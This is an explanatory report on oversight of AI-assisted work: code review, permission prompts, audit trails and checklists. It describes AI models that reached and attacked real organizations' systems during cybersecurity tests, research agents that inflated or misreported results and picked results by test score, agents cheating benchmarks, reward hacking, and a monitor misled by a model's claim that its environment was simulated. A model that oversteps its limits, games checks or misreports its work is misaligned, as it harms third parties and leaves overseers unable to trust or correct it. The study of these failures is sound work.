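The company was unusually keen on AI, and the tools helped its newer repositories more than its older ones, so results may differ elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that independent auditors should question AI researchers about their own work. To support this, it examines review data from 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026, and counts only what happened within eight weeks of a pull request's submission, so that newer pull requests would not look neglected just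 because they had had less time to be reviewed.

A pull request counted as AI-assisted if it carried a visible trace, such as a line crediting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had one. This is a minimum because many tools leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use surely contains a good deal of AI-written code.

For that group, the share of merged pull requests that got a human review barely changed, from 77% to 78% in early 2024 to 79% in June 2026, and it never went above about 82% in between. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 points lower, and was 71% in June 2026.

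That gap depends on how the repositories are weighted. The figures above count every pull request equally, so a few very busy repositories have a large influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead averaged the rates of individual repositories, giving more weight to those with more core contributors, the June 2026 rates were 78.1% for AI-assisted changes and 78.2% for the rest. The typical contributor therefore works on a project that reviews AI-assisted changes about as often as others, and the gap probably comes from repositories that merge many such changes with few people.

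Comments per changed line fell much more than review rates did. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand changed lines on the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, this figure had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36% for AI-assisted ones. In the 332 repositories active in every quarter studied, the levels were 52% and 36%, so newer projects explain little of the decline.

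Much of this decline comes from the size of the changes. Based on the published totals, the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600. Reviewers' comments on each fell by about a quarter, from about 1.4 in early 2024 to 1.1 in June 2026. AI-assisted pull requests averaged about 770 lines and also drew 1.1 comments. Reviewers seem to give a pull request roughly the same amount of attention whatever its length, so each line of a longer change gets less. Some of the added lines may not need comment, because the count includes generated files.

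For 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%. In repositories that were active throughout, the review rate for these accounts was typically about 40%, so part of the fall comes from newer projects. Routine updates might deserve little review, but Bodkin and colleagues did not classify the changes, so we don't know how many were routine.

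*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed another set of public projects, found that in mid-2025 more than half of merged pull requests written by agents had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the usual level for changes written by people. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the opposite trend in *Habituation at the Gate*, another 2026 paper, which found that individual reviewers approve more and comment less over time.

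Both may be right, since a project can review more of its pull requests while its reviewers look less closely at each. The comparison also depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. Earlier studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that for 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as independent, and less if not.

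### People who approve 97% of prompts

The clearest evidence of people clicking without reading comes from a different kind of approval. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic published the figure on its own site in August 2026, a week before it gave many subscribers a new default, a separate AI classifier that blocks dangerous actions and lets the rest run without asking. The company was justifying a change to its product, so it had a reason to show human approval in a bad light.

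The 97% figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. But in a planted-fault experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

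If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by about 1.1. After 50 prompts, the factor is about 1.02, no better than the lax check in the first section's invented example. These figures are approximate because the calculation mixes real users with paid testers.

The classifier does much better on the same measure. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in a sample from the company's own staff. That rate and the 11% of dangerous commands it let through in the experiment together give a diagnostic value of about 9.

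The comparison has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The classifier also looks worse on harder cases. In a test described in the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who do review every action carefully.

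It also reports that, among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

The same users are more careful with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users who know what they want can check a plan against it. Most people can't judge a shell command that way without stopping to work out what it does.

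### Why AI-written code is harder to read

Permission prompts are much shorter than pull requests, so people may review code more carefully than commands. Developers give several reasons to think that AI also makes code harder to review. Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100, and built a causal diagram from those claims by hand. The diagram describes what practitioners believe. It probably gives too much weight to vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell, and some of the texts may be AI-written.

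One complaint about reviewing agent-written code is that the intent is missing. A reviewer can ask a colleague why a change works as it does, but with agent-written code, often nobody decided. The reviewer then has to infer the purpose from the code and check the code against that, so a mistake in the purpose itself is almost impossible to spot. In the planted-fault experiment in the previous section, reviewers at least had a comment stating the correct discount rule.

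Practitioners also blame the fact that AI-written code looks clean and follows conventions even when it is wrong. Reviewers have long taken tidy code as a sign of a careful author, which was probably fair when tidiness took effort. AI tools write sound and unsound code equally tidily, so a reviewer who still relies on tidiness will approve both. Some practitioners respond by distrusting AI code from the start and reading it more slowly, and they think they catch more errors that way.

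The third explanation is fatigue. It is the only one that the studies here have measured, and they measured it only for permission prompts. Several practitioners find reading AI code for hours more tiring than writing code. They also worry that shallow review reduces the skill it requires, because people learn a code base by reading it closely.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of the 322 who answered questions about how review had changed, 71% agreed that they now focus more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. In interviews, some welcomed this shift because AI had already cleared up the small mistakes,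 but others said the size and number of pull requests had pushed them into it.

If reviewers look only at the design, a missing discount level or a wrong exclusion rule will get through unless something else catches it. Moving human review from individual lines to the design is therefore only as safe as the tools that now check the lines.

### Do automated reviewers lighten the load?

Developers in the same survey reported that AI review helped with quality and speed. Yet those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. This correlation might hide a benefit if the most overloaded developers were also the most likely to try the tools. The developers rated other measures more useful, such as giving reviewers more time and support and having authors check their own changes before submitting.

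The company with the doubling target shows how automated review can take work away from people without making the remaining work easier. Automated reviews reached 84% of its pull requests, but those with a written human comment still took longer than before the surge. He and colleagues measured how many changes the automated reviewers covered, not how many faults they found, so the effectiveness of those reviews is unknown.

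Practitioners disagree about how well AI review tools catch bugs. One article collected by Agarwal and colleagues reports that CodeRabbit caught about 82% of planted bugs, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. Other practitioners say such tools comment on style and miss faults that appear only when a program is under load. The researchers left the effect on code quality as an open question in their diagram.

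The answer probably depends on what the tool has to decide. Anthropic's classifier judges whether an action is destructive or goes beyond what the user asked for, and the command and the user's messages are often enough to tell. A reviewer of research code has to judge whether it computes what the researchers meant, which can't be determined from the code alone. An AI reviewer may also make the same misreading as the model that wrote the code.

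### Ritual or triage?

It makes sense for reviewers to spend less time on changes where a fault is unlikely or would do little harm. The best evidence that they sometimes do is the contrast between how they treat plans and permission prompts, and the extra comments on AI-written changes. The typical GitHub project also still reviews AI-assisted changes as often as others.

Triage can't explain the decline within a session, though, because a dangerous command is just as dangerous after 50 prompts as after five. Testers were less than a third as likely to refuse it after 50. Approving permission prompts one by one has therefore become mostly a formality, at least for people working as the testers did. For routine work, replacing it with a classifier tested on planted commands seems right.

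Code review is a harder case. The company began to route changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the study period, after the queue had built up, and He and colleagues don't show that it chose the changes by risk. Much of the uncertainty comes from approvals without comments, because someone who reads a change for an hour and finds nothing leaves the same record as someone who approves it in ten seconds.

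The share of faults that human reviewers catch depends heavily on whether people who approve a change without commenting have read it. For a rough calculation, suppose that faults are spread evenly over all pull requests, that reviewers who comment have read the change attentively, and that attentive readers notice about half of the faults, as in the planted-fault experiment. If no silent approvers read the change, human reviewers used to catch about 20% of all faults and now catch about 10%. If all silent approvers read it attentively, the share fell from about 45% to about 34%.

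Human review therefore catches fewer faults in either case, unless reviewers who approve without commenting now read more carefully than before, which is unlikely with twice the load. The loss would be smaller if the faults were concentrated in the changes that people still read, or if automated reviewers caught the faults that people now miss. Nobody has tested this by planting faults in this company's ordinary pull requests.

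## Who reads the audit trail?

Code reviewers get a request for each change, but an audit trail often has no assigned reader, so it can sit in storage until someone has a reason to open it. A case at Anthropic shows how long that can take and how much people can find once they look.

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. In one kind of test, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a fictional company's network. Every run leaves a transcript, an audit trail of the model's actions and the reasoning it wrote between them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of these tests, built by an outside partner, had a live internet connection that neither company knew about. In three of them, a model gained access to a real organization's systems.

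| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the three incidents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its partner and contacts the organizations |
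| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account |

The oldest of these transcripts were about three months old when Anthropic searched them for intrusions, and the search took a day. The two organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

The transcripts were the same in July as in April, but by July OpenAI's disclosure had given Anthropic a specific question to investigate, whether a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Without a question like that, there was far too much to read. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and six of them contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Spending ten minutes on each transcript would have taken one person almost 12 working years, so Anthropic had AI agents do the searching.

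### What the July search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across runs with internet access that its July review had missed. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January. The July review had covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have got online.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

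The four known incidents work a little like seeded faults, since a good search should find them. But a search that caught only half of such intrusions would still find all four about one time in 16. The test also wasn't blind, because Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search. The result is fairly good evidence that there are not many more such cases, and weaker evidence that there are none.

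### Who was supposed to be reading?

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before July the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. It doesn't give the sample size. Sampling is a good way to estimate how common a problem is, but a poor way to find a rare one. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six intrusions, and the reviewing program would still have had to recognize it.

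Reading an audit trail does not help if the reader dismisses the problems it reveals. Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its training environments, the tasks on which its models learn by earning rewards. Some of these environments let a model earn the reward by cheating. When a monitor flags one, a person decides whether the flag is right. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

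Attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in late 2013. According to a 2014 report by the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee, Target's security software raised alerts on November 30 and again on December 2, when the attackers began moving data out. Target did not stop them until after the Justice Department contacted it on December 12. The company later said that the staff responsible for such alerts had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. It also said that its systems log a vast number of events every week.

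Doctors who prescribe by computer also see more warnings than they can use. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues reported that outpatient clinicians overrode just over half of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. Overriding an alert was therefore often the right decision, which probably makes the alerts that matter harder to notice.

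Drug manufacturing has a more promising arrangement on paper. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2018 guidance on data integrity, whoever reviews a production or test record is also responsible for reviewing the audit trail of changes to it. If the rules require a review of the data before a batch goes on sale, the same person should review the audit trail then too. The trail therefore has a named reader with a deadline, a limited amount to read and the power to stop the batch. The trail may still be incomplete. In warning letters, the agency has repeatedly cited laboratories that switched off the audit trail on their instruments or reran tests until they got a passing result. These letters come from inspections that found problems, so they don't show how well the arrangement works elsewhere.

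### What logs reveal that a paper leaves out

Reading logs takes time, so it matters how much a reader learns from them. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI systems that can turn a research task into a finished paper. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of colored shapes and rejects others.

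In one experiment, researchers secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. The code showed that the system had used only part of the data it was given or had made up new test data. The finished papers sometimes did not mention this.

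Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. They ranked sets of five candidate experiments by their results on the training and validation data, which researchers are supposed to use when choosing between methods. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked the worst candidate before the swap, but it picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's figure rose from 1% to 10%. Picking a method for its test score tends to overstate how good it is. The paper reports only the chosen method and its good score, but readers can find the other four candidates in the log.

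To measure how much the logs and code help, the researchers built 200 projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. They gave each project to an AI auditor and told it what to look for. In one condition the auditor saw only the paper, and in the other it also saw the logs and code.

| Flaw | Flawed projects caught: paper only | With logs and code | Sound projects flagged: paper only | With logs and code |
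|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Test data used in training | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Misleading choice of metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best result | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rose from 51.4%, about what a coin toss would give, to 74.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of flawed projects caught with the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

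These figures also give the diagnostic value of a clean verdict. With the paper alone, the auditor cleared 56% of sound projects and 53% of flawed ones, a value of only 1.05. With logs and code, it cleared 70% of sound projects and 22% of flawed ones, a value of about 3.2. These values happen to be close to those of the lax and strict checks in the first section's invented example.

The real benefit could be smaller. Some flaws were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. For the projects that trained on test data, they changed the code and altered the logs to match, so the evidence was sure to be there. The auditor also knew which flaw to look for. It received the logs and code together, so the overall figures don't show how much each contributed.

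At a 30% false-alarm rate, if 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, the auditor would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. People checking these flags might well start dismissing them, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

### When the test itself is wrong

Logs can also show that a check rejected sound work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a benchmark's pass rate can't show whether an agent solved a task properly, whether it would manage similar work elsewhere, or whether it did something dangerous. They cite agents that found a test's answers online and agents that copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair.

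Kirgis and colleagues' own example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 tasks in which an AI agent deals with a simulated airline customer and must follow the company's policy. They ran 13 models and looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. AI judges then read the logs from these tasks and assessed whether the benchmark should have accepted the answer, and the researchers checked each case by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had a database or grading error.

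The researchers scored each agent by its estimated chance of completing a task five times out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the faulty tasks alone was about 1.6%. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers looked for errors mainly where agents had failed and would have been less likely to notice tasks that wrongly passed bad answers. But another team had independently reported many of the same errors, so the benchmark almost certainly had serious faults.

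These errors were in the tasks, so a careful designer could have caught many of them before any agent ran. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better benchmarks would help, but doubt that designers can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Some of what they found would not show up in the pass rate of even a well-built benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but when the simulated customer kept pushing for an exception, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to break the policy.

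They think that few evaluators read logs because it takes time and money, and because skipping it has few consequences. AI judges have to do much of the reading, and they can be wrong too. They suggest checking the judges by having people label some of the same logs and comparing the results. They also recommend starting with a specific purpose, as does *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The purpose determines which errors are tolerable. If the aim is to find rare, serious incidents, false alarms matter less than misses, because a person can check the few flagged cases. That works for a few dozen flags, but Anthropic's first scan produced 9.2 million.

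### Finding a number and tracing it

Often a reader only wants to know whether a number in a report is real. The obvious check is to search the agent's files for it. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works on the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. An AI judge had failed 114 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

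Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions and looked for the source of each one by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or other numbers that did not report a result. Of the remaining 211, 158 had a proper source and 53 did not. Six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are of this second kind.

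In some cases, an agent had reported a standard deviation as a mean or given its own method a competing method's score. In others, it presented the result of a single run as an average over several. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented either, because an agent may have calculated a value and never saved it.

People make this mistake too. The headline of Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, could lead readers to think the largest search uncovered the four incidents, when it only found them again. Both numbers are correct, and anyone who checked would find them in Anthropic's post.

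Searching for a claimed number among an agent's saved values is a weak check, because there are thousands of them and almost any short number will match one. Depending on the sample, this search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. When researchers changed the last digits of real claims to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a saved entry.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that tries to trace each number to the right result. First, it collects every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported value. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each entry:

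score = shared words / √(distinct words in the two combined × words around the number)

Finally, the program repeats this for ten slightly different values. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and none of the ten altered values scores as high. For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The program found 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits" and certified the claim. Another paper reported 0.1000, which matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting and scored only 0.11, so the program did not certify the claim. The people who labeled the claims agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

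The researchers also gave an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the human labelers saw. The three checks compare as follows on all 211 claims.

| Check | Supported claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears somewhere | 158 | 50 | 1.06 |
| AI model judges the source | about 150 | 19 | 2.7 |
| Program traces the source | 78 | 7 | 3.7 |

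These values are approximate because the sample deliberately included extra claims that the program had certified. The tracing program is the hardest for a bad claim to get past, and 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) had a proper source. But it left half of the supported claims in this sample uncertified, and it would certify only about 23% of all claims in such papers. Of the 126 claims it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so someone who treated "not certified" as "false" would be wrong most of the time.

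The AI model has the opposite weakness. It accepts nearly everything that is right, but also over a third of what is wrong. The two checks work better together. Among the claims not used for tuning, both checks accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. It would be sensible to trust the claims that both accept and have people examine the rest, starting with those both reject.

Certification rates also varied widely between agents. The program certified 76% and 63% of the claims by two agents built on OpenAI models, but only 8% to 17% of those by the other seven. The benchmark's AI judge gave the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 a high integrity score, but the program certified only 14% of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked at a few headline numbers per paper, which this agent got right. The program also misses so many supported claims that plenty of the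 other 86% may well be supported.

All of this comes from one benchmark, and two members of the research team did the labeling. Certifying a number confirms only that the result appears in the agent's files. If the experiment was badly designed, the number can be traced to its run and still be meaningless.

### Logs in a later investigation

The studies by Luo, Kirgis and Alfaqeeh and their colleagues were possible because somebody had kept more than the final result. Logs that no one plans to read are worth storing because they may later help answer questions nobody foresaw. But the January intrusion at Anthropic went undiscovered for about seven months, and the company might have prevented later intrusions if somebody had read the January transcript at the time.

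Even a complete log can mislead people about why something happened. In July, Anthropic concluded from the reasoning in the transcripts that its models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

By then, Anthropic had used the transcripts for experiments. It restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence the model saw, and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack after the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

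The third model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack in the original run when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic's first post treated this as an encouraging sign. But the model kept attacking on most of the reruns, so its good behavior in the transcript may have been luck. The transcript was accurate, but a single run is weak evidence of what the model usually does.

A model's account of its own actions can mislead automated readers too. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that watch a model live and block dangerous actions reliably caught this kind of behavior. The monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's written claims that its environment was simulated. The first stage of the 481-million-transcript search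 was harder to mislead because it looked for public web addresses, which appear in the record whatever the model writes about them.

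## Do checklists change the work or only the record?

A checklist can improve the work, because a question read aloud may remind someone of a forgotten step. It can also give other people evidence that the work was sound. Either benefit can occur without the other. Surgery is a good place to look at both.

### One list, two opposite results

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud at three points: before anesthesia (sign-in), before the first incision (time-out) and before the patient leaves the room (sign-out). Some items concern facts, such as the patient's identity, known allergies and the sponge count, while others require a conversation. For example, everyone gives a name and role, and the surgeon says which steps are critical and how much blood the patient may lose.

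In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. Each hospital first recorded how its patients fared without the checklist. It then received a report on where its care fell short, adjusted the checklist to fit its routine, and introduced it with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. At each hospital, a local investigator led the project, management had to support it, and a full-time data collector with no clinical duties tracked the patients.

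From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They used the province's health records to compare three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced at each of 101 hospitals.

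Both studies compare patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so anything else that changed in the meantime could affect the result. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals has a better design. Different parts of the hospitals started using the checklist in random order, so some patients had it while others did not. Haugen (2018), who led the trial, presented its results alongside those from Ontario.

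| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues | Haugen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 | 2 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 | 2,212 and 3,083 |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% | 19.9% to 12.4% |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

Complications and deaths at the eight hospitals fell by more than chance could plausibly explain. In Ontario, neither change was statistically significant, although the study covered 28 times as many operations. In Norway, complications clearly fell, but the fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

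### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know somebody is studying them (the Hawthorne effect), and staff at the eight hospitals knew. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, which makes a Hawthorne effect less likely, but staff knew about the study even when no collector was present. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

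A second explanation is that there was less harm to prevent among the Ontario patients. About 61% of them went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, and a fifth of the Ontario operations were on the eyes. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance, so the two studies' results on deaths differ less than the headline figures suggest. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which includes a modest benefit but not a fall by nearly half.

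Complications are harder to compare than deaths because they are much easier to miss. The data collectors in the eight hospitals followed each patient, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records and acknowledge that these may not show some changes.

The third explanation is that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals' own reports showed it was used in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued in an editorial that such figures were not credible (*The Hospitalist*, "Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely"). The province did not require formal team training, and most hospitals used a standard Canadian version of the list. Urbach and colleagues say that poor adherence may explain their result.

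Urbach and colleagues point to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed it and did not fall among the rest. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of this gap, because a team rushing to save a dying patient has less time for a form.

The eight-hospital data also suggest how the list might have worked. Teams gave antibiotics correctly to 56% of the patients who needed them before the study and to 83% afterward. At one hospital in a low- or middle-income country, that share rose from 30% to 96%, while surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Nearly all of that hospital's improvement came from fewer infections. Three hospitals had to start giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. The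 list therefore prompted a change in the work, and antibiotics are known to reduce infections.

Another hospital fits this account less well. Its teams performed all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversation within teams could explain the drop, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings. A trend unrelated to the checklist could also explain it, as could teams working more carefully because they were being studied.

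The Norwegian trial makes it harder to attribute the whole benefit to a trend. The complication rate was 11.5% in the 2,263 later operations where teams used the checklist, and 12.4% across all 3,083 later operations. The second figure is more reliable because it includes the teams that skipped the checklist. It still shows a large improvement, although results from two hospitals can't show what would happen under a mandate like Ontario's.

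### What the record said and what observers saw

Ontario's records may have been unreliable, since researchers elsewhere have repeatedly found gaps between the boxes ticked and the work observed in the operating room. In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021), an audit of patient notes at one hospital showed 100% compliance, while observers in the operating room found 3.5%. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations in five British hospitals where the checklist was mandatory. Teams attempted the time-out in 87% of operations but the sign-out in only 9%, and they went through all the required information in 55% of the time-outs. The share of operations with an attempted time-out ranged from 42% to 100% between hospitals but was similar across the four surgical specialties.

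In the Danish study *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared audio and video recordings of 45 gynecological operations with the electronic record, in which a nurse ticks off the checklist items. On average, the record listed 89% of the items as completed, while the video showed that teams had completed 47%.

| Checklist item | Ticked in the record | Heard on video at the right time |
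|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before the incision | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews critical steps | 91% | 69% |
| Anesthesia staff review their concerns | 89% | 22% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Team members introduce themselves | 96% | 7% |

The gap exaggerates how much work teams skipped, because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff checked the anesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, for example, but almost never said so. They counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to qualify. Introductions are an exception, because people can only make them aloud.

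In the published totals, teams introduced themselves in three operations, and the nurse ticked the item in all three. The nurse also ticked it in 40 of the 42 operations in which nobody introduced themselves. The diagnostic value of the tick is therefore about 1.05, no better than that of reading a paper without its logs in the earlier study of AI auditors. For the surgeon's review of critical steps, the value is about 1.09. The counts are small and come from a single operating room.

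Records can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. In the Danish operations, teams confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in all 45 times but recorded it only 39 times. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists across Canada, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said that staff marked the checklist complete when it was not. One surgeon said this was because a nurse who left it incomplete would have to tell a manager why the operation had gone ahead. Only about one in eighteen of the people invited took part, so the interviews show how false ticks come about but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

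The interviews also complicate the advice to adapt a checklist locally. Most of those interviewed had changed the list considerably, usually to fit the way they already worked. Sometimes the changed list no longer required the whole team to be present, so the team lost the conversation too. Whether adapting the list helps or does harm depends on whether staff use the chance to fix their routine or to protect it.

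Brown and colleagues show that the gap between recorded and observed compliance can shrink. Their hospital replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran a staff education campaign, coached particular teams and revised the process in response to complaints. Over five rounds of observation, compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. An audit of the notes could not have shown this improvement, because the notes already recorded 100% compliance before the changes. Brown and colleagues measured use of the list, not whether patients did better.

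### Checklists for researchers

Authors usually fill in a checklist alone, after the work is over, when it can improve only the description of the study.

The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. In a trial at the journal *PLOS ONE*, Hair and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group had to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist, and those in the other went through the usual process. Assessors who did not know which group each paper was in then checked the accepted papers against the guidelines.

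No paper in either group complied with all 38 parts of the guidelines. That is a very strict standard, but even among the individual parts, only the description of how the animals were housed and cared for improved, from 52% of papers to 74%. Hair and colleagues conclude that asking for the form is not enough, and suggest stricter editorial policies or a focus on a few key items.

In May 2013, the Nature journals introduced a checklist for life-science papers as part of a wider change in editorial policy. The NPQIP Collaborative Group (2019) compared papers from before and after the change with similar papers from other publishers. It checked whether the animal studies reported four safeguards against bias: random assignment, blinding, a sample size calculation and an account of any excluded animals. The share of these studies reporting all four rose from zero to about 16% at the Nature journals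 and stayed near zero at the other publishers.

The study was not a randomized trial, and most papers still fell short. The journals employ full-time editors who can hold authors to their answers, which may be why the policy did more than the form at *PLOS ONE*. A shorter list may also have helped. Similarly, code reviewers given a security checklist did not clearly do better than those simply asked to look for security faults.

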